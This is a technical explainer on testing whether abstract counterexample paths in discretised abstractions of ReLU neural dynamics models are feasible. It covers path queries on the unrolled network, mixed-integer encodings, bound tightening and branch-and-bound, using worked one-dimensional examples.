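# Checking whether abstract counterexample traces are feasible in a neural dynamics model

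## What an abstract counterexample is and why it may be spurious

A neural dynamics model is a trained neural network f that predicts a system's next state, f(x, u), from its current state x and input u. For a vehicle, the state might hold position, speed and heading, and the input might be a steering command. Feeding each prediction back in as the current state produces a trajectory. Engineers use these trajectories to plan or to test a controller without the physical machine, so they want to know whether a trajectory can lead from an ordinary starting state to a dangerous one. Simulation can find such a trajectory but cannot rule one out, because there are infinitely many possible starting states.

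A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite system can reach and either confirms a property or returns a path that violates it. To use one on the dynamics model f, an engineer divides the continuous state space into finitely many regions, called cells, and treats each cell as a single state of a simplified system, called the abstraction. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simple wheeled vehicle with three state coordinates, dividing the range of each coordinate into ten intervals to produce 1,000 box-shaped cells.

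The abstraction also needs transitions. Under the standard existential rule, cell P leads to cell Q if f sends at least one state in P into Q under at least one allowed input. Every state of a network trajectory lies in some cell, and every step satisfies this rule, so the corresponding cells form a path of the abstraction. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) state this as a theorem for deterministic systems without inputs in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*. The abstraction therefore over-approximates the network. If no abstract path leads from an initial cell to an unsafe cell, no trajectory of the network does either, and the safety proof is complete.

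A path to an unsafe cell in the abstraction does not prove that the network can reach an unsafe state. Under a given input, a single state has one successor, but a cell usually has several, and the abstraction allows all of them. If one cell covers the whole space, the abstraction permits every sequence of states, as Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out. An abstract counterexample is a path from an initial cell to an unsafe one that the model checker returns. It is feasible if the network has a trajectory through those cells in that order, and spurious if it has none.

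### The refinement loop

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), describes a procedure, usually abbreviated CEGAR, that uses spurious counterexamples to refine the abstraction. It starts by running the model checker on a coarse abstraction. If the checker finds no violation, the original system is safe and the loop ends. If it finds one, a feasibility check decides whether the reported path corresponds to a real execution. If it does, the violation is genuine and the loop ends. If the path is spurious, the refinement step splits a cell to remove that path, and the model checker runs again.

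Kurshan's localization reduction had already used counterexamples this way in 1994, but it could only keep or discard whole variables. Splitting cells allows smaller changes. Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 registers, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinement steps, their tool found a previously unknown bug.

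The feasibility check starts with the set of initial states in the first cell. It computes all successors of that set and keeps those that lie in the second cell, then computes the successors of the remaining states and keeps those in the third, and so on along the path. The path is spurious exactly when one of these sets is empty. For a neural dynamics model, the same question can be written as a system of constraints on chained copies of f.

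That work concerned finite systems, mainly hardware. *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) extended the loop to systems with continuous state, which include neural dynamics models. No published system appears to run the entire loop on a learned dynamics network. The closest work is on neural policies, which are networks that choose the actions in a planning problem. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) presented such a loop for these policies, and *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) later extended it to systems with random outcomes.

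### A spurious path made of real transitions

Computing the exact set of states that f reaches from a cell is often impractical, so tools enclose it in a box or a polytope. The enclosure may touch a neighbouring cell that the true set misses, which adds a transition that f cannot make. Peper and colleagues give this as the source of spurious counterexamples. It is a common source, but a path can also be spurious when all its transitions are real.

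An example with a single state variable and no input is enough to see why. The network has one ReLU unit, the usual building block of the networks in this field, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Let

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.75 + ReLU(2x − 3)

and let the cells be A = [0, 1], B = [1, 2] and C = [2, 3]. Trajectories start in A, and C is unsafe. Below x = 1.5 the ReLU unit outputs zero and f(x) is just 0.5x + 0.75. Above 1.5 the unit is active and f(x) becomes 2.5x − 2.25, which climbs five times as steeply.

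The transition from A to B is real, since the state 0.8 moves to 1.15. The transition from B to C is also real, since 1.9 moves to 2.5. The abstraction therefore contains the path A, B, C, and the model checker reports it. But the path is spurious, because no state that starts in A follows it. The network maps A onto the interval [0.75, 1.25], so states that enter B from A land in [1, 1.25]. A state x in B moves to C only if 2.5x − 2.25 ≥ 2, which means x ≥ 1.7. The states that arrive from A are all well below 1.7, and one more step takes them only to [1.25, 1.375].

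The path is spurious because of how the abstraction joins transitions. No enclosure was too large, so computing the transitions more tightly would not remove it. B represents only that a trajectory is somewhere between 1 and 2, so an abstract path can enter B at one end and leave from the other. Peper and colleagues call the abstraction "memoryless" for this reason, although they raise the point about trajectories that seem to stay in one cell forever. The same problem occurs in Clarke and colleagues' original illustration, which has twelve states in four cells of three. The path enters the cell containing states 7, 8 and 9 at 9, but the only way onward starts from 7.

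A feasibility check has to track which states can be reached from the initial cell along the entire path, because comparing each cell only with its two neighbours can miss a spurious path. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (Tian and Duan, 2011) proposes a test that uses only these neighbours. It calls a cell a failure state if no state in it can both be reached from the previous cell and lead to the next, and its algorithm reports a path as real if it has no failure state. A failure state, such as B, does prove that the path is spurious, but a longer path can be spurious without one. Suppose the second cell of a four-cell path contains states a and b, and the third contains u and v. The initial cell leads only to a, a leads to u, b leads to v, and only v leads to the unsafe cell. The second cell passes the test because of a, and the third passes because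 v can be reached from b. But no trajectory from the initial cell reaches v, so the path is spurious.

The same example shows a difficulty with refinement. To remove the path A, B, C, the loop must separate the states that enter B, [1, 1.25], from those that exit to C, [1.7, 2]. The states in between can go on either side. Clarke and colleagues show that finding the smallest adequate split is NP-hard in general, and in practice they put the leftover states with the exiting ones. In the example this cuts B at 1.25, which removes the path A, B, C. But the lower piece of B leads to the upper piece, and the upper piece leads to C, so the checker now returns a path that is one step longer. This path is also spurious, and it leads to a cut at 1.375, then to one at 1.4375. The cuts approach 1.5 but never reach it. Putting the leftover states with the entering ones is no better, because the cuts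 then move down from 1.7 to 1.58 to 1.532, again towards 1.5.

A single cut at 1.5 would have finished the proof, provided that the point 1.5 belongs to only one of the two pieces. The network sends [1, 1.5] into [1.25, 1.5], so trajectories from A can never leave the lower piece of B. No other choice of intervals works, because a cell with 1.5 in its interior always contains states that climb towards C. Rümmer (2025) notes in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* that removing one spurious path may leave others of different length. In a finite system, refinement must eventually stop because a cell with one state cannot be split. For infinite state spaces, Clarke, Fehnker and their co-authors state that the refinement loop may run forever.

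The example deliberately has the ReLU unit switch on at 1.5 as well. Any ReLU network divides its input space into convex polytopes, as *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) explains, and follows a single linear formula on each. One natural approach is to split cells along the polytope boundaries. That would work immediately here, but in general the boundary that a safety proof needs depends on where trajectories go over many steps, and it need not match any polytope boundary.

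### Feasible, spurious or unknown

With exact sets of successors, the feasibility check can determine whether a path is feasible or spurious. Clarke and colleagues could rely on this in 2000 because their systems were finite. For continuous systems the exact sets are rarely available, so a check has to use larger sets that contain them. Clarke, Fehnker and their co-authors explain that if one of these larger sets is empty, the path is certainly spurious, but if none is empty, the check is inconclusive because the remaining states may be ones that the enlargement added.

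Suppose a crude bound in the example places the states entering B in [1, 1.8] instead of [1, 1.25]. That interval overlaps the exit region [1.7, 2], so the check cannot refute the path. No trajectory follows the path, so the check cannot confirm it either, and the verdict is unknown.

A check that finds a trace feasible should return a witness, which is a concrete starting state and sequence of inputs whose trajectory visits the cells in order. The loop can then stop and report that the model is unsafe. One witness is enough for this, but it gives little information about the rest of the initial cell. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) classifies cells of starting states in a related setting. It marks an entire cell unsafe after one falsifying trajectory, but acknowledges that other states in the cell may be safe.

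A spurious verdict is a proof that no trajectory follows the path, so the loop can remove the path and continue. Splitting a cell and recomputing its transitions is always safe, whatever the check returned, because the finer abstraction still contains every trajectory. But if the loop deletes a transition without proof, just because a search found no witness, it may delete real behaviour and end up certifying an unsafe model.

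An unknown verdict does not establish whether the counterexample is feasible or spurious. The loop can spend more effort on the same path, split cells anyway, or stop without an answer. Ordinary software verification can also be inconclusive. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) describes a model checker for C programs that ends with a proof, a feasible counterexample or a timeout.

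There seem to be no figures for how often path checks on learned dynamics are inconclusive, but a neighbouring problem suggests that such results can be common. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports on earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), who studied a neural feedback system, in which a neural controller runs in closed loop with the system it controls. They divided the state space into 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 simulations in each to look for violations, and tried to prove the remaining cells safe by computing bounds over up to three control steps at once. For one controller, 3,868 cells were neither falsified nor proven safe. These results are for cells rather than paths, so the percentage does not carry over, but path checks can be inconclusive for the same reason, which is that the bounds are too loose to prove anything and the search has found no bad trajectory.

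*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) is closer to the present case because part of the system it verifies is itself a learned model. It describes how large cells give loose bounds and often stay unknown, while smaller cells help but multiply the calls to the verifier, including calls in regions that one large cell could have settled.

### Feasible in the model and real in the world

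All three verdicts are about the network. A witness proves that f has a trajectory into the unsafe cell, but even a more thorough feasibility check will not show whether the physical system would behave the same way.

The network may predict a crash that could never occur in the real system, or fail to predict one that could. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose learned model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is safe, when forklift traffic that the robot has never seen makes it dangerous. A correct proof about such a model would not establish safety in the real warehouse, because the model omits the forklifts.

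Small errors in a model can matter as much as large omissions. In the three-cell example, trajectories of f that start in A stay at or below 1.5 forever. If the real system's next state is instead f(x) + 0.01, the path A, B, C remains spurious, because states entering B now reach at most 1.26 and the exit to C is still near 1.7. But a trajectory from x = 1 passes 1.5 on its fifth step, where the steeper branch of f takes over, and enters C on its tenth step at about 2.51. Any constant upward error, however small, eventually has this effect.

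*Neural Abstractions* (2023) trains a ReLU network to imitate known dynamics, then uses a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints to certify how far the two can differ anywhere in the region of interest. Adding that margin to the network's output gives a model that contains all the behaviour of the original system, so a proof that the model is safe also applies to the original. A counterexample found in the model may still be spurious, because the margin also allows trajectories that the original system lacks.

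This route needs the true equations, and people often train a dynamics model because they don't have them. They then have to rely on evidence from data. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) builds its cells in a learned, compressed state space and links the unsafe ones to the real system only with a stated statistical confidence. An older paper, *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016), learns a probabilistic model from observations and uses hypothesis testing to decide whether its counterexamples are spurious. There, "spurious" has a different meaning. It describes counterexamples that the real system's behavior does not support, so a path can be spurious even if the learned model can follow it.

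## Turning an abstract path into a query on the unrolled network

The feasibility check that Clarke and colleagues describe carries a set of states forward from cell to cell. With a neural network this soon becomes awkward, because every ReLU unit can bend the set, and after a few steps it may consist of a great many polytopes. The alternative is to ask a solver for one trajectory that follows the path. For an abstract path P(0), P(1), …, P(T), the solver must find states x(0), …, x(T) and inputs u(0), …, u(T−1) such that

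- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) for every t from 0 to T−1,
- x(t) lies in the cell P(t) for every t from 0 to T,
- every u(t) lies in the set of allowed inputs, and
- x(0) is an initial state and x(T) is an unsafe one.

This is the path query. A solution is a witness, and if there is no solution, the path is spurious. Clarke and colleagues prove that the query and the set-based check agree for finite systems, and the same holds for continuous states if the sets are exact. In the three-cell example, a solution would be a number x(0) in [0, 1] with f(x(0)) in [1, 2] and f(f(x(0))) in [2, 3], but no such number exists.

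The last condition in the list is needed even though P(0) is an initial cell and P(T) an unsafe one, because grids rarely line up with the unsafe region. The implementation in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, for instance, treats a grid cell as unsafe if it overlaps that region at all. Without a separate condition on x(T), a trajectory that ends in the safe part of such a cell would count as a witness.

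Peper and colleagues define each cell to include its lower edge but not its upper one. Integer-programming solvers accept only inequalities that include the boundary, so the query includes both edges. This can only add solutions, so if the solver finds none, the path is still infeasible. However, a witness that lands exactly on an edge may belong to a neighbouring path.

### What the copies share

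The path query contains T copies of the network, each feeding the next. *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* (Say, Sanner and Thiébaux, 2019) uses the same construction for planning. The aim is to find the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, given a ReLU network that has learned a system's transitions from data. The method chains the network over the horizon and writes the result as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Further constraints cover the first state, the goal at the end, and limits that apply throughout.

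A path query needs nearly the same program. It has no reward to maximise, the unsafe region replaces the goal, and the limits on the state differ between steps because each step has its own cell. An exact query still has to contain these constraints, although neural network solvers have changed a lot since 2019.

The copies of the network share weights and biases, which are fixed by training and enter the query as constants, but each step has its own variables. In Say and colleagues' encoding, these represent the state, the action, the output of every ReLU unit and whether that unit is on or off. A network with 200 ReLU units, unrolled for ten steps, therefore has 2,000 on/off variables.

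Each ReLU unit needs a separate on/off variable for each step. In the version of the three-cell example that adds 0.01 at each step, the ten-step trajectory into C has the unit off in the first five copies and on in the last five. A query that used one variable for all ten copies would miss this trajectory and could certify an unsafe system as safe.

Because the copies are identical, anything proved about one copy for all permitted states and inputs holds at every step. To help their solver, Say and colleagues bound the reward for a single generic step based on which hidden units are on or off, then add the resulting inequality to every copy. They found the extra computation worthwhile on long horizons. A path query could reuse other one-step facts in the same way, such as a limit on how far the state can move.

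If a neural controller π chooses the inputs, the constraint u(t) = π(x(t)) replaces the free choice of u(t). Each step then also contains a copy of the controller.

### Exact path, action sequence or endpoints

If a query fixes the cell at every step, a "no" answer rules out only that abstract path and any longer path that begins with it. These may be a tiny fraction of the remaining paths. If each cell has four successors, about a million ten-step paths start from a single initial cell. Splitting a cell afterwards may also remove other paths, but the query doesn't show whether those paths are feasible.

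Where transitions carry labels, such as "brake" or "second gear", the loop can keep the labels and drop the interior cells. At each step, the query then fixes the input, a range of inputs, or the choice of network if separate networks model separate modes. It keeps the first cell and the unsafe region at the end. An infeasible query rules out every abstract path from that cell to the unsafe region with the same labels, whichever cells lie in between. With K cells there could be up to K^(T−1) such paths, although the abstraction will normally contain far fewer.

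Vinzent and colleagues refine their abstractions this way for neural policies. They keep the sequence of operators, which are planning rules that state when an action applies and what it changes. They call this a stronger refinement than using the cells, because several unsafe abstract paths may share the same operator sequence. They test one candidate along the sequence instead of solving the full query, which would need a copy of the policy at each step. The argument about shared sequences also applies to a dynamics model if its inputs are discrete or the abstraction divides them into ranges. If the inputs form one undivided range, there is no action sequence to keep.

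If the labels are dropped as well, the query contains only the initial states, T transitions and the unsafe states. This endpoint query is a form of bounded model checking, a standard technique for programs and circuits. A "no" answer rules out every abstract path of length T from an initial cell to an unsafe one. In the three-cell example, nine abstract paths first enter C on the tenth step, differing in how long they stay in A before moving to B. A "no" to an exact-path query rules out one of them, while a "no" to the endpoint query rules out all nine. Neither query covers the ten additional paths at horizon 11.

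Rümmer describes how such a "no" can also improve the abstraction. The solver's proof can be used to compute an interpolant for each step, which is a condition on x(t) that holds at that step for every trajectory from the initial states and fails for every state that can still reach the unsafe region at step T. Dividing the cells along these conditions removes all abstract paths of that length to an unsafe cell. In the example, x(1) ≤ c works for any c with 1.25 ≤ c < 1.7. If the solver happened to return 1.5, the safety proof would be finished at once, but the two-step query gives it no reason to choose 1.5 over the other values.

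Allowing the unsafe state to occur at any step up to T covers all the shorter horizons in one query. Even then, as Rümmer points out, a "no" answer does not generally distinguish a safe system from one whose first error comes after step T.

A witness from any of these queries is a real unsafe trajectory of the network, so the loop can stop even if the trajectory passes through different cells from the ones the model checker reported. An endpoint query is therefore more useful whether or not it finds a witness, but it requires a larger search.

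Some evidence on this comes from neural policies with two hidden layers and known dynamics. Vinzent and colleagues compared their refinement loop with several methods in the model checker nuXmv, including bounded model checking. Bounded model checking found an unsafe path in five of the six cases where one was known to exist. On one sliding-tile puzzle it took 16.5 seconds, compared with 221.5 seconds for the fastest configuration of their tool, but on a transport problem it took 246 seconds, compared with about one second. It could not prove any policy safe because it covers only a bounded number of steps. So endpoint queries look useful for finding witnesses, at least on small networks, but these results don't show how well they would rule out paths of a learned dynamics model.

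Queries between these extremes are also useful. Many solvers can report which constraints a proof of infeasibility used. If the proof did not use the cell at step 3, the loop can drop that cell, and the infeasibility result then covers every path that agrees with the original at the remaining steps. In the example, two steps of f take A to [1.125, 1.375], which does not intersect C, so the constraint that x(1) lies in B was unnecessary.

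### How interior cells help the solver

The interior cells often matter because the range of possible states can grow quickly without their constraints. If the example starts anywhere in B = [1, 2], then without these constraints the state lies in [1.25, 2.75] after one step, [1.375, 4.625] after two, and [1.4375, 9.3125] after three. If the path stays in B throughout, the cell constraints limit the range to a width of at most 1 at every step.

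They also restrict earlier states. For x(t+1) to lie in B, x(t) can be at most 1.7. If x(t-1) must also lie in B, it can be at most 1.58. A solver that propagates these limits in both directions may refute the path before it has to consider separate cases.

Narrow ranges help because they determine which ReLU units are on. When x is in A, the input to the example's only ReLU unit, 2x − 3, is between −3 and −1, so the unit is off and that copy of the network reduces to one linear formula. In B the input ranges from −1 to 1, so the solver must consider both the on and off cases.

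Vinzent and colleagues describe this effect in earlier experiments on single transitions of neural policies. Coarse cells gave the policy network large input regions, which slowed the solver calls, especially for larger networks. Finer cells made each call faster but increased the number of abstract states, so total running time was lowest at an intermediate cell size. Cell size probably matters at least as much for a path query, because the query contains many transitions and a loose range at one step widens the range at the next.

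An endpoint query can get part of this help by including bounds that all trajectories satisfy, such as those found by propagating a box forward from the initial states. It cannot include the reported cells, because that would narrow the query.

### Finding where the path breaks

Unlike a "no" to the full query, the set-based check shows where the path fails, because it can stop at the first empty set. Clarke and colleagues' algorithm returns the position of the failure and the last nonempty set. In their twelve-state example, the fourth set is the first empty one, so refinement splits the third cell.

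Peper and colleagues give the same recursion for continuous states. They describe splitting the cell where the set becomes empty, but that cell has no reachable part to separate. To remove the path, one has to split the cell before it, as in Clarke and colleagues' procedure.

A solver can do the equivalent with a series of shorter queries. The query for prefix k includes only the cells P(0) to P(k) and k copies of the network, and only the last query includes the unsafe condition. If the path becomes infeasible at step 3 of 20, the solver never has to process the other 17 copies. An infeasible prefix also rules out every other abstract path that starts with the same cells.

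For a feasible path, most of these queries are unnecessary. One could instead query the full path first and look for the shortest infeasible prefix only if the path is infeasible. Every extension of an infeasible prefix is also infeasible, so a binary search finds the shortest one in a 16-step path with about four more queries. Some of these queries cover many steps, though, so checking prefixes from the shortest up may still be faster when paths tend to become infeasible early. A stretch in the middle can also be infeasible regardless of the steps before it, which is the basis for cutting a long path into windows.

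The cause of a break can come before the break itself. In the earlier four-cell path, trajectories run through a to u, but only v, which follows b, leads to the unsafe cell. The prefix check succeeds until the last transition, so refinement separates u from v. The checker can then return a second path, through b and v, and refinement now separates a from b, which is where the original path first went wrong.

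Vinzent and colleagues avoid much of this backtracking. They find the shortest infeasible prefix, take the condition that failed, and work out what must hold at each earlier step for that condition to be true. They then add all of these conditions to the abstraction together. Their operators change the state by linear formulas, so they can calculate the conditions by simple substitution. But pulling a linear condition back through a ReLU network generally gives a union of polytopes, which is much harder to use as a cell boundary.

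### Disturbances, residual models and memory

A bounded disturbance adds an unknown w(t) to each step, so that x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), where every component of w(t) is between −ε and ε. The solver chooses w(t) within those limits, just as it chooses the input. In the three-cell example, the path A, B, C stays spurious until ε reaches about 0.32. At that value, the disturbance can lift a state from 1.25 to 1.57 on the first step and to 2 on the second.

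If the error is an unknown constant, one variable w shared by all copies of the network describes it better than separate variables. Separate variables allow more trajectories, so a path that is infeasible with them is also infeasible with a constant error, but a witness may depend on errors that change from step to step. Error bounds can also vary across the state space. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* takes the worst error over each cell when it computes transitions. An exact-path query could do the same at each step because it fixes the cell, but an endpoint query would need either one global bound or extra constraints for how the bound varies.

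Residual models predict the change in the state and add it to the current state, so x(t+1) = x(t) + g(x(t), u(t)). Peper and colleagues model their wheeled vehicle in this form, with equations instead of a network. Adding the current state introduces only a linear term into the path query, but the solver must account for both parts depending on the same x(t). The example's f is also a residual model, with g(x) = 0.75 − 0.5x + ReLU(2x − 3). For x in A, g(x) lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Adding the ranges of x and g(x) separately gives an upper limit of 1.75, which exceeds the 1.7 needed to exit to C, so this calculation cannot refute the path. The true upper limit is 1.25, because the change is largest at x = 0 and smallest at x = 1.

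A recurrent model also carries a memory vector h(t) from step to step, so each copy of the network takes x(t), h(t) and u(t) and returns x(t+1) and h(t+1). The memory is part of the model's full state even if the cells ignore it, so the query needs a condition on h(0). If every run starts with zero memory, that condition is h(0) = 0. If a path can begin in the middle of a run, h(0) must range over a set that contains every memory the model might hold at that point. This set will usually also contain memories that no real run could produce, and a witness that starts from one of these is not a genuine trajectory. Cells that divide only x(t) also give the solver no bounds on h(t) beyond any built into the network. Models that take the last few states as input are easier to handle because their memory consists of variables already in the query.

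### Latent states

In some models, an encoder network compresses an image or a long list of measurements into a short vector, the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state. The path query is unchanged if we only need to know whether this model has a trajectory through certain latent cells. It is harder to relate the answer to the original states, because many of them can have the same latent state.

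*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, from December 2025, gives an example in which a state (x, y) moves to (x + y, 0.1x − y) and the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next sum is 1.1x, which cannot be computed from z alone. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but their next sums are 1.1 and 0 respectively. A latent model that predicts a single successor for each z would therefore miss some of the system's real behaviour.

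The method adds a variable c, which ranges over a fixed set, to represent the information that the encoder discarded. The learned model predicts the next latent state from z and c, with a bound on its error. The method uses Gaussian-process regression, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It checks an abstraction as a whole without testing individual paths. In a path query, c would become a free variable c(t) at each step, much like a disturbance.

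This keeps all the real behaviour but allows some that is not real. In the example, the new x is the old z, so the sum two steps later is always 1.1 times the current one. A query that chooses the discarded information afresh at each step loses this connection, so it can return a path that is feasible in the latent model but that no original state follows.

Safety proofs in the latent space carry over to the original system. The paper's specification requires trajectories to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe regions. If every abstract path from a latent cell does this, the paper's theorem guarantees the same for every original state in the domain that the encoder maps into that cell. The stated confidence in this guarantee is at least 99.99% in the experiments. For the guarantee to hold, the latent unsafe region must contain the encoding of every unsafe original state, and it inevitably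 contains the encodings of some safe ones too.

An unsafe latent path is therefore much weaker evidence. In one test, the method compressed a six-dimensional system with an obstacle to two dimensions and labelled some latent cells as certain to violate the specification. Only about 40% of the trajectories that started in those cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely. In another test, the method compressed a robot's position and 24 distance readings to two dimensions, and a safe trajectory and an unsafe one began in the same latent cell.

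To find an original initial state that matches a latent witness, the query can include the encoder as an extra network at the front and require the state's encoding to equal z(0). Running the learned decoder on z(0) is not enough, because its output may not encode back to z(0). The paper's encoder is convex by design, so the method can search for a matching state by optimisation. Where a simulator exists, simulating the original system from that state can confirm that the system is unsafe. If the simulated trajectory is safe, another state with the same encoding may still follow the abstract path.

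## Solving the query exactly with integer programming or SMT

If we already knew whether each ReLU unit was on or off at every step, each unit would reduce to a linear formula and the path query to a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with many thousands of variables. The hard part is finding an on/off pattern that works, or showing that none does. Integer-programming solvers represent each on/off choice by a 0-or-1 variable, while SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers represent it by a logical statement that is true or false. Given enough time, either kind will find a witness or prove that the path is spurious.

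### Encoding a ReLU unit

Let z be the input to a ReLU unit and y its output, and suppose that z always lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive. Add a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ U·a
- y ≤ z − L(1 − a)

When a = 0, y ≤ U·a forces y to be 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If the bounds show that a unit is always on or always off, it doesn't need the variable a, only y = z if it is on or y = 0 if it is off.

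*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025) uses this encoding for neural controllers and credits it to an earlier verifier, MIPVerify. It is a big-M encoding, which uses a large constant M to switch off a constraint that does not apply. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (Wu, Say and Sanner, 2019) uses the simplest version, with one M in place of every U and every −L. The program that Say, Sanner and Thiébaux adapted for long horizons comes from that paper's planner, HD-MILP-Plan.

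The bounds have to be correct, because the four inequalities also force z to stay between L and U. If a real trajectory takes z outside that range, the encoding excludes it, and the trace may be feasible even if the solver finds no solution.

Dynamics models usually learn from standardised data, where each input has its mean μ subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation σ, but the cells are in raw units such as metres or degrees. Wu and colleagues fold the standardisation into the trained network. They divide each weight w on an input by that input's σ and subtract the sum of μw/σ over all inputs from the unit's bias. The network then accepts raw values, and the solver needs no extra variables.

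### Why loose bounds hurt

An integer-programming solver first relaxes the query by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into a linear program. If the relaxed query has no solution, the path is spurious and the solver can stop.

With a free to vary, the four inequalities allow every y from ReLU(z) up to the straight line that joins the point (L, 0) to the point (U, U):

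y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5 when L = −1 and U = 1, and up to 50 when L = −100 and U = 100. With such loose bounds, a solver can satisfy the constraints of almost any later cell by setting a few units half on, so the relaxation rules out very little. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of integer-programming solvers on their basic encoding to this weakness.

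A path query has an advantage here because the cells already limit each state. Interval arithmetic can carry those limits through the network. To bound each unit's weighted sum, it sets every input to the extreme that makes the sum largest, then to the extreme that makes it smallest. This takes little compute but ignores dependencies between the inputs, so the bounds widen from layer to layer. Akinwande and colleagues instead use CROWN, a tighter bound-propagation method.

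The solver can also compute bounds itself by minimising and maximising a variable subject to the constraints of the query. Wu and colleagues do this for states and actions. Each optimisation can be as hard as the original query, so they limit the solver's time and keep the best bound it has proved, which is looser but still valid.

Even the tightest possible values of L and U leave some slack in the relaxation when several variables feed a unit. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(v + w), where v and w both lie between −1 and 1, so its input lies between −2 and 2. At v = 1 and w = −1 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 1. Since v is at most 1 and w is at least −1, the output cannot exceed w + 1. Adding this inequality lowers the limit at that point to 0. Akinwande and colleagues describe a general family of such inequalities, due to Anderson and others. The number of inequalities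 grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so they suggest adding them only as needed.

Wu and colleagues add a different inequality, which limits a unit's output to at most the sum of the positive contributions to its input. Together with the computed bounds, this greatly shortened solving times for networks with two hidden layers, but the extra computation was not worthwhile for networks with one.

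### Branch-and-bound on the three-cell path

To see the whole procedure, add an input to the three-cell example:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.75 + ReLU(2x(t) − 3) + u(t), with u(t) between 0 and 0.2

The cells are still A = [0, 1], B = [1, 2] and C = [2, 3], and the query is whether some trajectory goes through A, B, C. The unit is off everywhere in A, so it is off in the first copy of the network, and x(1) = 0.5x(0) + 0.75 + u(0), which is at most 1.45.

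In the second copy, suppose the bounds come from cell B alone. The ReLU input z = 2x(1) − 3 then lies between −1 and 1, so the unit needs a variable a, and its inequalities are

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ 2x(1) − 3
- y ≤ a
- y ≤ 2x(1) − 2 − a

In the relaxation, the solver can choose x(1) = 1.45 and a = 0.45, which permits y = 0.45. With u(1) = 0.2, the next state is 0.725 + 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 2.125, which is inside C. No real trajectory takes these values, because at x(1) = 1.45 the unit's input is −0.1 and its output is 0. But the relaxation cannot exclude C, so the solver has to branch.

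The solver creates one subproblem with a = 0 and another with a = 1. With a = 0, the unit contributes nothing, and x(2) is at most 0.725 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 1.675, which is too low to reach C. With a = 1, the ReLU input must be at least 0, so x(1) must be at least 1.5, which contradicts x(1) ≤ 1.45. Neither subproblem has a solution, so the path is spurious.

Tighter bounds would have made the branching unnecessary. If the solver first combines x(1) ≤ 1.45 with the limits of B, it finds z ≤ −0.1, so the unit is off and a can be removed. Commercial solvers try many deductions of this kind before branching.

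If the inputs can instead go up to 0.35, x(1) can reach 1.6, and the relaxation allows x(2) up to 2.5. With a = 0, x(1) can be at most 1.5 and x(2) at most 1.85, so the solver discards that case. With a = 1, it finds a witness that shows the path is feasible: x(0) = 1, u(0) = u(1) = 0.35, x(1) = 1.6 and x(2) = 2.1.

In larger queries, the solver repeatedly solves the relaxation, picks an on/off variable with a fractional value, and splits the problem in two. It discards a subproblem when the relaxation has no solution, and stops with a witness when it finds a solution in which every on/off variable is a whole number. Fixing one unit often determines others because it narrows the states that can follow, so the solver usually visits far fewer subproblems than there are on/off patterns.

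Proving the path A, B, C spurious does not show that the model is safe, because the longer path A, B, B, C is feasible with inputs up to 0.2. Starting from x(0) = 1 and applying the largest input at each step gives 1.45, then 1.675, then 2.1375. The cells leave two units undecided in the three-step query, and in this trajectory the first is off and the second is on.

A feasibility query needs no objective, so tools such as OVERT, discussed below, ask the solver to minimise the constant 0. An objective can still be useful. If the solver drops the condition that x(T) is unsafe and instead maximises how far x(T) gets into the unsafe region, the result shows how far short x(T) falls when it can't get there. For inputs up to 0.2 in the example, the true maximum is 1.675, a shortfall of 0.325.

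### Results on learned transition models

The closest published tests of this encoding on learned dynamics come from planning. Wu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 100,000 simulated transitions for each of three problems: controlling the water levels of connected reservoirs, heating the rooms of a building, and steering an agent across a maze with a slippery centre. They gave the unrolled networks to CPLEX, a commercial solver, and ran it on a laptop for up to one hour per problem. Most horizons were 8 to 20 steps.

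Network depth mattered more than problem size. The reservoir and heating models had one hidden layer, and the planner could handle versions with ten reservoirs or sixty rooms, although the sixty-room problem was only two steps long. The navigation model needed two hidden layers to be accurate, and the planner sometimes found no feasible plan for a 20-step navigation problem with smaller movements.

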